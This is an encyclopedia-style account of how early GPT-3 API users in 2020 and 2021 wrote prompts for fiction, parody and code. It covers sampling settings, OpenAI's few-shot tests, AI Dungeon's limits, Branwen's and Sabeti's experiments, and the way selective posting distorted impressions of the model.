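# Prompt programming by GPT-3 API users in 2020 and 2021

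## GPT-3, its published tests and the API of June 2020

Prompt programming means getting a language model to do a task by writing and revising the text that the model continues, without changing the model. The practice developed in the summer of 2020 around OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, with scores on dozens of benchmarks, and from 11 June it let selected outsiders use the model over the internet. They wrote kinds of prompts that OpenAI had not tested in the paper. Some of these prompts revealed abilities that the benchmark scores had not shown or had understated.

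### How the model produces text

GPT-3 is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from the web, only to predict the next token. Tokens, the units of text that GPT-3 processes, are words or pieces of words from a list that a procedure called byte-pair encoding fixes in advance.

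A model with only this training is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. If a prompt ends with a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, because web pages often list several questions together.

The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the text that the model produces after it is the completion. At each step the network computes a probability for every token on its list, given all the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole completion $t_1,\dots,t_n$ is therefore a product of the single steps:

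$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Such products soon become very small, so people instead add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the individual probabilities. Users of OpenAI's service could read these numbers and see, for instance, that the right answer had been only slightly less probable than the wrong one on the screen.

GPT-3's context window holds 2,048 tokens, shared between the prompt and the completion. At the paper's average of about 0.7 words per token, that is roughly 1,400 English words. The model's weights do not change during use and nothing carries over from one request to the next, so whatever a user wants to convey about a task must fit within those 1,400 words.

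Two settings matter for nearly everything that users later reported. One is temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature $T$ it draws token $i$ with a probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to that token. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the software uses those probabilities unchanged at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same completion every time.

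The other setting is best-of ranking, in which the service generates several completions and returns the one with the highest probability under the model. GPT Tools' *The Unofficial OpenAI API glossary*, a user-compiled list of terms, lists it as "Best Of". Best-of ranking can find answers that temperature 0 misses, because the most likely first token does not always begin the most likely completion. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a token of probability 50% and its best continuation has probability 30%, for 15% overall, while the right answer starts with a token of probability 40% and its continuation has probability 90%, for 36% overall. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the first token of the wrong answer. Ten samples at temperature 1 will include the right answer about 99% of the time, and ranking will then select it.

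In the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* an API user claimed that this had happened in some of the failures then circulating online. The user explained the mechanism but gave no runs to check. Another participant objected that tests with and without ranking test two different algorithms, so it should be no surprise if their results differ. Both points seem right. Ranking does not add knowledge to the model, but success rates with and without it are different quantities, and a report of either needs to name the setting.

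### The tests of May 2020

When OpenAI wrote its paper, the usual way to apply a language model to a task was to fine-tune it, which means to train it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of solved examples. Brown and colleagues did not change the model's weights and instead put the task into the prompt. They tested three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction in plain language and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example. A few-shot prompt contains as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100.

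The datasets fell into nine groups:

- predicting the next word or the ending of a passage
- factual questions without access to reference texts
- translation
- working out which noun a pronoun refers to
- common-sense and science questions
- reading comprehension
- SuperGLUE, a standard collection of eight language tasks
- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- new tasks that OpenAI devised for the purpose, among them arithmetic, unscrambling words, using invented words and writing news articles

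An appendix prints a sample prompt for nearly every task. This is one for unscrambling anagrams:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
skicts =
```

The target completion is "sticks". In the few-shot condition, 100 solved examples came before the unsolved one. Most question-answering prompts were even simpler, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" at the end for the model to continue.

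For each test question, the researchers drew the solved examples at random from the task's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. More examples usually helped, but not always. Where a task had a development set, a batch of questions kept aside for tuning, they tried different numbers of examples on it and used the number that worked best on the test set.

Multiple-choice and free-answer tasks were scored differently. On multiple-choice tasks, the model did not write an answer. The researchers computed the probability it gave each option and counted the most probable one as its choice, in most cases after dividing by length so that short options had no advantage. For three datasets, they divided the probability of an option after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are likely anywhere, because this had raised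 scores on the development set. On free-answer tasks, they used beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial completions at each step. A user who entered the same prompt into OpenAI's service and read one completion was therefore not exactly repeating the published test.

How the researchers chose the wording of the prompts is harder to reconstruct, because the appendix gives the finished formats and mostly omits the alternatives. For some prompts, they evidently considered what kind of document the text might come from. The pronoun task, for example, opens with "Final Exam with Answer Key", and one reading task with "READING COMPREHENSION ANSWER KEY". Others look like leftovers of a data pipeline. The prompts for one set of inference questions begin with "anli 2: anli 2:", an internal label that is meaningless to a reader. The researchers mention that they tried several phrasings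 without success for one task, which was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The GPT-3 researchers improved accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, by changing the prompt format. An ordinary passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a base model gives some of its probability to words that would continue the sentence. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 got 76.2% right. The researchers then rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises preceded by solved examples, and accuracy rose to 86.4%. With only one example, however, the new format scored 72.5%, below the zero-shot result. It also cut the score of the smallest model in the family from 42.7% to 22.0%. Whether the format helped therefore depended on both the model and the number of examples.

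Outside the scored tests, OpenAI's researchers worked with GPT-3 much as users later did. When they gave it the first sentence of a news article to continue, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies or follow-up tweets. They fixed this by putting three earlier articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the new one. For a poem in the style of Wallace Stevens, they tried a few prompts, then generated four completions at temperature 1 and published all four.

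### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues call what happens in the few-shot condition "in-context learning". In their account, the model acquires a broad set of skills during training and uses them to adapt to a task when it is given examples in a prompt. Their best evidence comes from artificial tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. GPT-3 correctly removed random symbols from between the letters of a word in 8.3% of cases with no example, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with many. The researchers conclude that the model appears to learn such tasks at run time, though they could not confirm that the training data contained nothing similar.

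Other results in the same paper fit this pattern less well. On the harder set of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4% with no example, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with many. On the original pronoun test, it scored 88.3%, 89.7% and 88.6%. The examples made little difference on these tests, either because the model could already do the task or because it could not and a few dozen examples did not help.

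"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses "few-shot" and related terms that are meant to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task or recognises an old one. Its discussion of limitations describes a spectrum between the two, on which different tasks may fall at different points. According to the paper, translation must be learned in training, whereas the use of invented words seems to be learned on the spot. The paper's title and vocabulary are less neutral, and readers mostly remembered the word "learners".

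The difference matters in practice to anyone who writes prompts. If the model learns a task from the examples in a prompt, the prompt needs them, and more should help. If the examples mainly identify which known task the model should do (later writers called this hypothesis task location), a well-chosen description or a suggestive first line might work as well without any examples, and badly chosen examples might point to the wrong task. OpenAI's tests could not distinguish between these explanations because they varied the number of examples far more than the wording around them.

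### Score and ability

A benchmark score depends on the model, the prompt format, the examples in the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and the rule for marking answers. GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA with one prompt format and 86% with another, using the same weights. An ability ordinarily means something the model can do under some reasonable prompt, so a score from a single format is not enough to measure it. Finding prompts that show such abilities is now called elicitation.

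This makfailures weaker evidence than successes. A model that fails a task under one prompt might do it under a better one, while reliable success on new questions shows an ability even if other prompts failed. But someone who can try any number of prompts and stop at the first good completion can "find" almost anything. A prompt can give the answer away without its author noticing, and random answers to a yes-or-no question are right half the time. If every failure is blamed on the prompt, no result could ever show that the model lacks an ability. The claim that a model has an ability is testable only when the person making it fixes the prompt first, runs it on questions that weren't used to write it, and counts every completion.

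Published scores can also be too high. A bug in OpenAI's filtering left some benchmark text in GPT-3's training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues compared scores on the full tests with scores on only the questions that had no overlap with the training data. They found little difference for most tests, but marked the results for the pronoun test and a test of everyday physics with an asterisk.

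### The API

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a service that let other people's programs send a prompt and get a completion back. The company described the interface as "text in, text out" and told users that they could "program" it with a few examples of what they wanted. It said it kept the weights because the API would bring in revenue, models of this size were expensive to run, and it could cut off misuse. It also asked for help to "explore the strengths and limits of this technology", which users went on to do extensively.

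The API began as a private beta. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, only "qualified customers" would get in, and they would pay nothing for the first two months. Companies such as Reddit, Quizlet and Replika had tried it before the launch, as had researchers at the Middlebury Institute. According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, everyone else filled in a form about their background and reasons for applying, and OpenAI admitted applicants in batches. OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft on 22 September.

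Access was no easier for academics. In the same month OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applicants to its separate programme for researchers, which had started with "a very limited number" of people and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. A university group that wanted to run a controlled study of prompt formats in 2020 was therefore at the back of a long queue, while start-ups, programmers and hobbyists with good applications were already using the API. This probably explains much about the form in which the first findings appeared.

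By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API and more than 300 applications used it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in all supported countries and added a library with dozens of sample prompts.

Most people first used GPT-3 in the Playground, a web page with a large text field, a button to generate text and settings on the right. trickster.dev's *Introducing GPT-3* lists the four base engines on the menu from most to least powerful: davinci, curie, babbage and ada. OpenAI later added engines trained to follow instructions. Packt's *Diving deeper into the Playground* notes that davinci was the default, so users who didn't change the engine were using the largest model.

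At first, OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of these engines. About a year after the launch, EleutherAI, a volunteer group of researchers, ran four standard tests through the API and compared the results with the table in the GPT-3 paper. The scores below come from two of the tests.

| API engine | Closest model in the paper | LAMBADA, API | LAMBADA, Brown and colleagues | HellaSwag, API | HellaSwag, Brown and colleagues |
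|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million parameters | 51.6% | 54.3% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 62.4% | 63.6% | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5% | 70.3% | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| davinci | 175 billion | 74.8% | 76.2% | 78.1% | 78.9% |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the best ending to a short description. On all four tests davinci scored within a point and a half of the published GPT-3, and OpenAI later confirmed the sizes. So when a user got a better result from davinci than the paper had reported, the reason was probably the prompt or the settings, and was unlikely to be a stronger model behind the API. The scores do not quite prove this, because OpenAI said that it was constantly upgrading the service and EleutherAI's figures date from 2021.

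### AI Dungeon as a way in

People without an invitation to the API could reach GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton built the first version at a student hackathon, and it ran on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In July 2020 his company, Latitude, offered paying players a new model called Dragon. AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* describes the model as based on GPT-3 and released after several weeks of work with OpenAI and fine-tuning on the game's own data. Many subscribers wrote custom openings and put questions to GPT-3 instead of playing the adventure.

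On 2 August Walton warned against this on Twitter, where he posts as nickwalton00 (2020). The game was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general", he wrote, and he gave reasons:

- The first piece of text after any custom prompt came from GPT-2. Latitude had arranged this to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API.
- Latitude had fine-tuned Dragon on text adventures, so it was no longer a base model.
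- The model received only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story, half of GPT-3's window.
- The game blocked certain tokens, for quality or safety, and trimmed unfinished sentences from the output.

The GPT-2 substitution is the most serious problem with early reports. Players who judged GPT-3 by the first reply to their prompt were actually judging GPT-2. One subscriber answered that he had paid specifically to get GPT-3 and asked where Walton had disclosed the substitution before. Walton replied that it affected a tiny share of requests. That was surely true of the game as a whole, but it didn't help people who were using the game to run tests.

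Players also had fewer controls. An API user in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* believed that the game offered no best-of ranking, which would have multiplied Latitude's costs and done little for storytelling. The same user complained that some players reported on "GPT-3" without selecting Dragon. The game also kept no record of the replies that players discarded.

A failure in AI Dungeon is thus very weak evidence that GPT-3 lacks an ability. A success is stronger evidence that GPT-3 has one. If Dragon did something unrelated to adventure stories, the fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught it, and the ability probably came from GPT-3. This inference holds only if the player reported how many attempts it took and did not edit the text. No one can now check these results by using Dragon, because Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* lists the model of that name as a 17-billion-parameter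 model from another company, AI21.

### Where the prompts went

Users shared their findings on platforms they already used, mostly Twitter, where they usually posted screenshots or short videos. *Generation Text*, a news item on the beta testers, mentions business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code. Users posted longer collections on personal blogs, with prompts that others could copy. People debated the meaning of the results on forums such as LessWrong. API users also had OpenAI's own user channels and a wiki of prompts. The official documentation required an API login, so outsiders who saw a result often could not look up what a setting did.

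A benchmark paper reports an average over thousands of questions, while a screenshot shows a single completion that the user chose. The opening post of *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* explains how easily this selection misleads. The Playground and the game both worked like autocomplete, so it felt natural to undo a dull reply, try again, or trim the end. People then shared their interesting transcripts but not the boring ones, and readers passed on the most striking of those they saw. The first reply in the thread disagreed, arguing that bad prompts and bad settings distorted the picture far more than selection did, and that critics were even keener to share failures than enthusiasts were to share successes.

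No one in the thread had the numbers to determine which distortion was larger, but several people had suggestions. One player had begun marking every retry in his transcripts, describing the range of replies and including failed runs. Someone else proposed rewording each prompt several ways to see whether a result depended on the exact words. The most demanding proposal was to write down a prompt and a stopping rule precisely enough for several people to run them independently, and then report how often the method worked.

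## Fiction, poetry and parody from June 2020

The longest early record of what API users did with GPT-3 is "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", a web page of fiction, poems and jokes by Gwern Branwen. Branwen, a writer and researcher who had already fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry, got access to the API from OpenAI in June 2020 and wrote up his impressions after about a week. The page includes the completions he liked, the prompts behind them and advice on writing prompts.

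Branwen has revised the page for years, so some of it is not evidence about 2020. Its warnings about AI Dungeon mention events of March and June 2021, a list of his worst failures refers to June 2024, and he compares some of GPT-3's answers with GPT-4's. Other people's posts help to date the rest. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, opened on 15 July with a link to the page, and on 23 July a member copied a whole poem and its prompt into the thread. *Fun with GPT-3* (2020), a programmer's blog post of 18 July, praises the Harry Potter parodies. The best-known samples therefore date from the first weeks of the API. None of these posts repeats Branwen's estimate of how many completions he discarded, but in that passage he compares GPT-3 only with older models, which suggests that he wrote it early too.

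### What Branwen tried

Many of Branwen's poetry prompts imitate the front matter of a book. The prompt for "The Universe Is a Glitch" introduces ten poems, with metaphor, rhyme and metre, by "the latest cutting-edge contemporary poets". GPT-3 continued with the monologue of a vast machine that is breaking down. One MetaFilter member admired the poem's coherent story and line breaks, and another called it "cut price Ecclesiastes". A Reddit reader interpreted it as the story of a superintelligent AI that encounters an idea that persuades it to shut itself down. The poem hardly rhymes, and Branwen blamed GPT-3's general weakness at rhyming on byte-pair encoding.

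Branwen was proudest of using GPT-3 to recreate the machine-written poetry in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), a book of comic stories about two rival inventors. One inventor builds a machine that writes poetry, and the other tries to defeat it with absurd requests, such as a six-line poem about a haircut in which every word begins with S. The letter rule is harder for GPT-3 than the subject because the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

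Branwen also repeated a conversation that Alan Turing had imagined, in which a questioner asks a machine for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. In the Playground's chat mode, GPT-3 produced five lines over two replies and then kept repeating them. After he switched off the automatic chat formatting, GPT-3 wrote fourteen lines, none of which mentions a bridge. Most were lifted from Gray, Spenser, Marvell, Shakespeare and Keats. A completion can therefore look accomplished to readers who don't recognise that its lines are copied.

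The Navy Seal parodies are based on a piece of "copypasta", a text that people paste into forums over and over. In the original, a man who claims to be an elite soldier threatens a stranger who has insulted him. Branwen first asked for versions on other subjects without giving any examples, and none of his prompts worked. With three or four existing parodies in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote more than 27 new ones, including a version in the voice of the Old Testament God and one for a mathematical Platonist. It also began to generate new subjects for the parodies.

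### His advice on prompts

Because GPT-3 is a base model that continues documents, Branwen advised users to ask what document would contain the desired text and how a human author would have begun it. To get a simple summary, for example, a user can write that a second-grader has asked what a passage means, add the passage and start the parent's answer. In July 2020 the artist Mario Klingemann used a prompt with no instruction. According to SciLogs' *An AI walks into a bar, and it writes an awesome story*, he supplied a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and GPT-3 wrote a full-length essay about Twitter in a recognisably Victorian style.

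If the model drifts into another kind of text, Branwen recommends that the user write the beginning of the target text. A heading such as "parody" could also introduce a review, a list or a fan-fiction preface, and two or three sentences of an actual parody rule out most of these.

A prompt should contain only relevant detail, because human authors seldom mention things that are irrelevant to what follows. One of Branwen's prompts introduced classic poems rewritten by an artificial intelligence. GPT-3 wrote the poems, then added explanations of neural networks and a discussion of why such machines could never be creative. Branwen had mentioned the AI only to name the poems' author, but the model continued as if it were the topic. He also found that strings of keywords, which had helped steer GPT-2, did little for GPT-3 or made its output worse.

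Branwen set the temperature high for fiction, up to 1, and low for questions with a right answer. He set top-p to about 0.95. Top-p restricts each draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to the chosen value, so 0.95 removes very unlikely tokens that can derail a sentence. The Playground also offered penalties on tokens that had already appeared. He generally advised against these because fiction and verse need repetition, but he used slight penalties for many of his samples.

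Best-of ranking needed more care, because the most probable completion of a poem is often a loop of repeated lines or a famous poem the model has memorised. Branwen could not get a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" at any setting, even after he wrote in lines that changed the plot. He solved this by generating the opening at high temperature without ranking, then ranking five completions at a time once the poem had several lines unlike anything in print. By then the prompt no longer resembled the famous poem, so the most probable continuation was more likely to be new. He reports this as the best method he found but does not compare results with and without it.

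### From failure to success with one parody

The writer Scott Alexander had asked whether a program could retell *Harry Potter* in the voice of Ernest Hemingway. Branwen first gave GPT-3 Wikipedia's summary of the first book and asked for the same plot in Hemingway's style. The output repeated the summary word for word and then added a joke that Hemingway would have given up at the word "Harry".

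Next he removed the summary from the prompt, put the topic "literary parodies and homages" at the top, and described Hemingway's style at length as terse, manly and hardboiled. GPT-3 generated obscene one-line verdicts on a series of books, including a nonexistent novel by Woodrow Wilson. He then asked what would have happened if Hemingway had written the book. GPT-3 generated twelve chapter titles, then the contents page of a fantasy novel about Google, and finally an imaginary author's reasons for writing parodies.

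These completions are all plausible continuations of the prompt, but none is a parody of Hemingway. Branwen got parodies by presenting the text as a collection of *Harry Potter* parodies in the style of famous authors. Under Hemingway's name, he wrote three sentences himself: "It was a cold day on Privet Drive. A child cried. Harry felt nothing." GPT-3 continued in the same clipped style ("Death didn't leave him less dead than he had been a second before"), then added the heading "By Jane Austen" and wrote parodies under more than twenty other names. To get longer parodies, Branwen started again with a longer example, or wrote a prompt about a schoolgirl whose homework was to write at least 1,000 words in the style of H. P. Lovecraft.

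The results are uneven. The entry for George Orwell is just the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and doesn't mention Harry. Some entries are a single line, and at least one author seems to be invented.

Three sentences can hardly have taught GPT-3 how Hemingway wrote, let alone Jane Austen. This case therefore fits the task-location hypothesis well, since the model could already imitate these writers and the example prompted it to do so. It is unclear which change to the prompt mattered, because the successful version had a new heading, a plural ("parodies"), a byline and an example, and Branwen did not test them separately.

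Readers could easily confuse a prompt with the model's output. Literary Hub's *From Hemingway inspired fan fiction to pun filled poems* quotes the opening on Privet Drive as GPT-3's work, although Branwen had supplied those sentences as the prompt.

### Sabeti's four prompts

In July 2020 another API user, Arram Sabeti, tested how much one line of a prompt affects the quality of a story in his blog post *GPT-3* (2020). He used the same made-up title, "They Come From The Earth", and author, John Vickersonik, in every prompt and changed only the line above them. The first version described an "award winning" short story and the second a short story. In the third, the writer presented the story as his own work and added "plz enjoy". The fourth gave fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction, as the source.

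Before running the prompts, Sabeti expected the quality to fall in this order. He ran each one until he had five stories, using a temperature of 0.75, a top-p of 1 and a frequency penalty of 1, which makes a token less likely each time it appears. Four of the 24 runs produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice, and he left these out. He printed the other 20 openings, lightly trimmed.

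Sabeti found what he had expected. The "award winning" prompt produced sentences such as one about pilgrims watching a ship while buses "hissed up the coast". The fanfiction.net label produced a story in which children find cockroaches in the dirt and their parents call in scientists, and he noticed more spelling and grammar mistakes. A model that predicts text continues at the level the prompt implies, so a plain prompt may get plain work from a model that can do better.

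Sabeti fixed the prompts and the number of stories and published everything that counted as a story, so the design avoids selective posting, the worst problem with the screenshots on Twitter. The judging is weaker, because he was the only judge, knew which prompt had produced each opening, and gave no scores. The groups also overlap in quality. One fanfiction.net opening, about a hungry hunter with a can of beans, is livelier than the one in the "award-winning" group about three monsters caught in the headlamps of a van. He also does not report which prompts produced the four discarded runs. With five stories per prompt, the effect on spelling and register is believable, but the full ranking of the four prompts is only an impression.

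A month later, in *AI Fan Fiction* (2020), Sabeti claimed that GPT-3's prose, given the right prompt, was significantly better than average fan fiction. He also mentioned plenty of non-sequiturs that were "easy to select out". He was therefore comparing GPT-3's selected output with everything that human fans post, including the parts an editor would have cut.

### The selection rate as a measure

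Any page of chosen samples is hard to judge because it reflects the taste of the person who chose them as well as the ability of the model. One reader of a later GPT-3 imitation, made with a program that lets the user explore alternative continuations as branches, could not decide how impressed to be without knowing how many branches the humans had looked at.

Branwen replied by using the amount of selection to compare models, estimating how many completions he had to read from each to find one worth showing. For an older kind of network that writes letter by letter, he estimated thousands for a pleasing page. The smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on poetry, took a few hundred poems, and the largest took 50 to 100. With GPT-3 and a prompt that worked, he needed about five, perhaps only three.

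If a share $p$ of completions is good enough, a user reads $1/p$ of them on average to find one, and the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one success when the success rate is one in five, but about a 6% chance when it is one in 75. This difference matters to a writer, and a gallery of each model's best poems would hide it.

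The rate also limits how much credit the curator can take for a poem. Choosing one of $n$ finished poems supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which is 2.3 bits for one in five and 6.6 for one in a hundred. Both are tiny compared with the information in a poem. The limit rises quickly if the user makes selections while generating the poem. Someone who picks the best of five candidates for each of 20 lines supplies up to 46 bits, in effect choosing among 95 trillion poems. Branwen partly worked this way. He did not edit GPT-3's words, but he deleted sections he disliked and generated them again, so a poem on his page may have involved more selection than a single choice of one in five.

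His estimate has other weaknesses. It starts "once the prompt is dialed in", so it leaves out the failed prompts, which were most of the work for the Hemingway parody. He published no count. He judged his own results, knew which model had written them and may have lowered his standard for the newer one. Elsewhere on the page he guesses that the samples are roughly the best of two, which is hard to reconcile with one in five unless he was counting something different. Still, the reported improvement is at least tenfold, and only a very large bias could account for all of it.

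Branwen did report one complete batch, the 40 "Tom Swifties" that GPT-3 wrote after he gave it about 50 examples. In a Tom Swifty, an adverb makes a pun on what Tom has just said. Branwen counted at least four real puns and three doubtful ones, or 10% to 18% of the batch. Literary Hub quoted one of the four, without indicating that most of the batch contained no pun: "'She was kind of cute before all that plastic surgery,' Tom said cosmetically."

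The selection rate also depends on who is judging. CJW, a fiction writer with API access, wanted prose that would surprise him as William Burroughs's cut-up experiments did. He liked some of GPT-3's analogies and two-sentence horror stories, but he found his attempts at longer narrative "functional" and never interesting, so by his standard their selection rate was zero. He mostly used OpenAI's ready-made templates with one example, so Branwen could have blamed the prompts. CJW himself wrote that some other writer was probably already proving him wrong.

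### Published work made with GPT-3

Newspapers and literary publishers soon printed GPT-3's prose, with very different amounts of editing. On 8 September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to a note below the piece, GPT-3 received an introduction and instructions to write about 500 words in simple language on why people have nothing to fear from AI. It produced eight essays. The editors combined the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in places. They said this took less time than editing many human contributors. GPT-3 wrote the sentences, but the editors selected them and determined much of the structure, which the headline did not indicate.

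K Allado-McDowell's book *Pharmako-AI* grew out of exchanges with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Allado-McDowell would write a passage, let the model continue it, and then respond to the continuation. The book prints the human and model text in different typefaces, so readers can see how much the human text steers the rest, but not which continuations Allado-McDowell rejected.

Vauhini Vara's "Ghosts", which *The Believer* published in August 2021, comes closest to an experiment. Vara had never managed to write about her sister's death from cancer. She began the story nine times, writing more of it herself each time, and let GPT-3 finish it. Her own words are in bold. According to her introduction, she and her editor only added paragraph breaks and shortened a few of the stories, leaving GPT-3's inconsistencies and untruths in place. The first version starts from a single sentence about the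 diagnosis, and GPT-3 continues it with the sister's recovery. As Vara writes more, her prompts include more about her actual loss for GPT-3 to build on. Branwen's advice to begin the target text oneself works here too, but the better versions also contain more of Vara's own writing.

### Tests with readers who do not know the source

OpenAI had already tested its models' free writing, with stricter controls and a narrower question. Brown and colleagues gave models of several sizes the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had them write an article of about 200 words for each. Software chose the completions so that researchers couldn't pick the good ones. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles alongside the real ones. They correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written an article 52% of the time for the largest GPT-3, where guessing would give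 50%, and 86% of the time for a deliberately bad small model.

Results for individual articles varied widely around the averages. Readers were right only 12% of the time about GPT-3's most convincing article and 61% of the time about its least convincing one. A user posting a screenshot would naturally have chosen the most convincing article. The test measured only whether a short news item could pass as human writing, and even a dull item can pass. It could not have shown that GPT-3 was able to parody Hemingway, or that the words "award winning" might improve a story.

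Researchers now test literary claims in similar ways. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had graduates of creative writing programmes, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing the source. When the models had only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, while lay readers were divided. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both style and quality.

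Branwen wondered in 2020 whether anyone would still need to fine-tune a model on literature, since GPT-3 seemed to have learned most of it already and a good prompt could bring it out. For close imitation of a single author, the 2025 result suggests that prompting leaves much of a model's ability unused. The result does not test his view directly, because the models tested had been trained to follow instructions and answer as assistants, which may have flattened their prose in a way that GPT-3's training had not.

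## Code and text conversion from July 2020

Readers can disagree about whether a parody works, but a web page made from a description either has the buttons the user asked for or lacks them. In July 2020 API users began to post programs that converted plain English into web pages, design files and database queries. The usual prompt for such a program was a short series of pairs, each with an input followed by the output the user wanted. An invented prompt for web pages might look like this:

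```
description: a red button that says Stop
code: <button style={{backgroundColor: 'red'}}>Stop</button>

description: large text that says Welcome
code: <h1>Welcome</h1>

description: a search box
code:
```

The most likely continuation is code for a search box. GPT-3 would then probably make up another description and write code for it, so the program cuts the completion at the first blank line. The user types only a description. The program adds it to the end of the prompt, sends everything to the API and displays the result. OpenAI's few-shot tests had used solved examples in a similar way, including for French-to-English translation, which other researchers re-examined in February 2021.

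### Shameem's page generator

On 13 July 2020, Sharif Shameem, co-founder of the start-up Debuild, announced on Twitter that he had built "a layout generator" with GPT-3. The user described a page, and GPT-3 wrote it in JSX, a notation that combines HTML-like tags with JavaScript. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a survey of the first month's projects, notes that Shameem's program also rendered the code, so viewers could see the finished page.

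One request, quoted in Business Insider, was for "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons" with the labels "Search Google" and "I'm Feeling Lucky". The program produced a copy of Google's home page. Because the request named every element, GPT-3 only had to choose the right tag for each one, put them in order and fill in details such as spacing. The training data probably also contained code for Google's page, since beginners often rebuild it as an exercise.

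Another request was for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10. GPT-3 could write code that draws new random values whenever the page loads, or write out five fixed colours and numbers. The two versions look the same in a screenshot, so a reader would have to see the code to tell whether GPT-3 treated "random" as a programmer would.

On 17 July Shameem posted what he called "a functioning React app". React is a JavaScript library for interactive pages, so the code had to respond to clicks. One of his apps raised and lowered a balance, and another kept a to-do list. A developer shared the post in a programmers' forum thread, *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends*, and feared that only the styling would be left to do by hand. Someone with eight years of front-end experience replied that many earlier tools were supposed to make the job obsolete,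 and that this one might speed up the boring parts.

Shameem's generated code often worked, and when it didn't, it tended to need small repairs. Without a count of the failed requests, the success rate is unclear. Business Insider also reports that Shameem trained his tool on code from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, which would make it more than prompt programming. For the July demonstrations, this is probably a misunderstanding, because ordinary beta users could not yet train the model on their own examples, an option OpenAI had mentioned in its launch post.

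A few pairs in a prompt can show a model that descriptions come first, that code follows and that the code should be JSX, but they cannot teach it JSX itself. Around the same time, another user, Harland Duman, had GPT-3 write CSS, the code that controls a page's colours and layout, without giving it any examples. Both demonstrations fit the task-location hypothesis.

### Converters for designs, queries and prose

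Jordan Singer's demonstration is harder to explain in this way. On 18 July, Singer, who posts on Twitter as jsngr (2020), presented a plugin for the design program Figma that drew an app's screens from a user's description in words. Singer had invented a simple notation for the contents of a Figma canvas and put a few examples of it in the prompt. GPT-3 converted the user's description into this notation, which Singer's own code then converted into commands for Figma.

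GPT-3 could not have seen Singer's notation in training, so it had to learn the rules from the examples. How much it had to learn depends on how closely the notation resembled formats common on the web. Singer's demonstration is still better evidence than Shameem's of learning within a prompt, although it attracted attention for the finished designs.

Much of the finished design came from ordinary code in Singer's plugin rather than from GPT-3. The plugin arranged the elements in the frame, fetched photographs from the image site Unsplash and took icons from a free collection. It also reused code from an earlier plugin of his that carried out commands such as "add a blue square". Singer said that more was happening in the plugin's logic "than I'd like to admit".

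Some demonstrations also inspired others. In *I build my ideas #8* (2020), a 19 July newsletter that is evidently Singer's, the writer describes seeing Shameem's examples and wondering what he could do with his earlier Figma work. The plugin appeared five days after Shameem's first post. Singer needed only a working prompt and some old code, whereas a benchmark team would have had to choose the task, write test questions and agree on a scoring rule before it learned anything.

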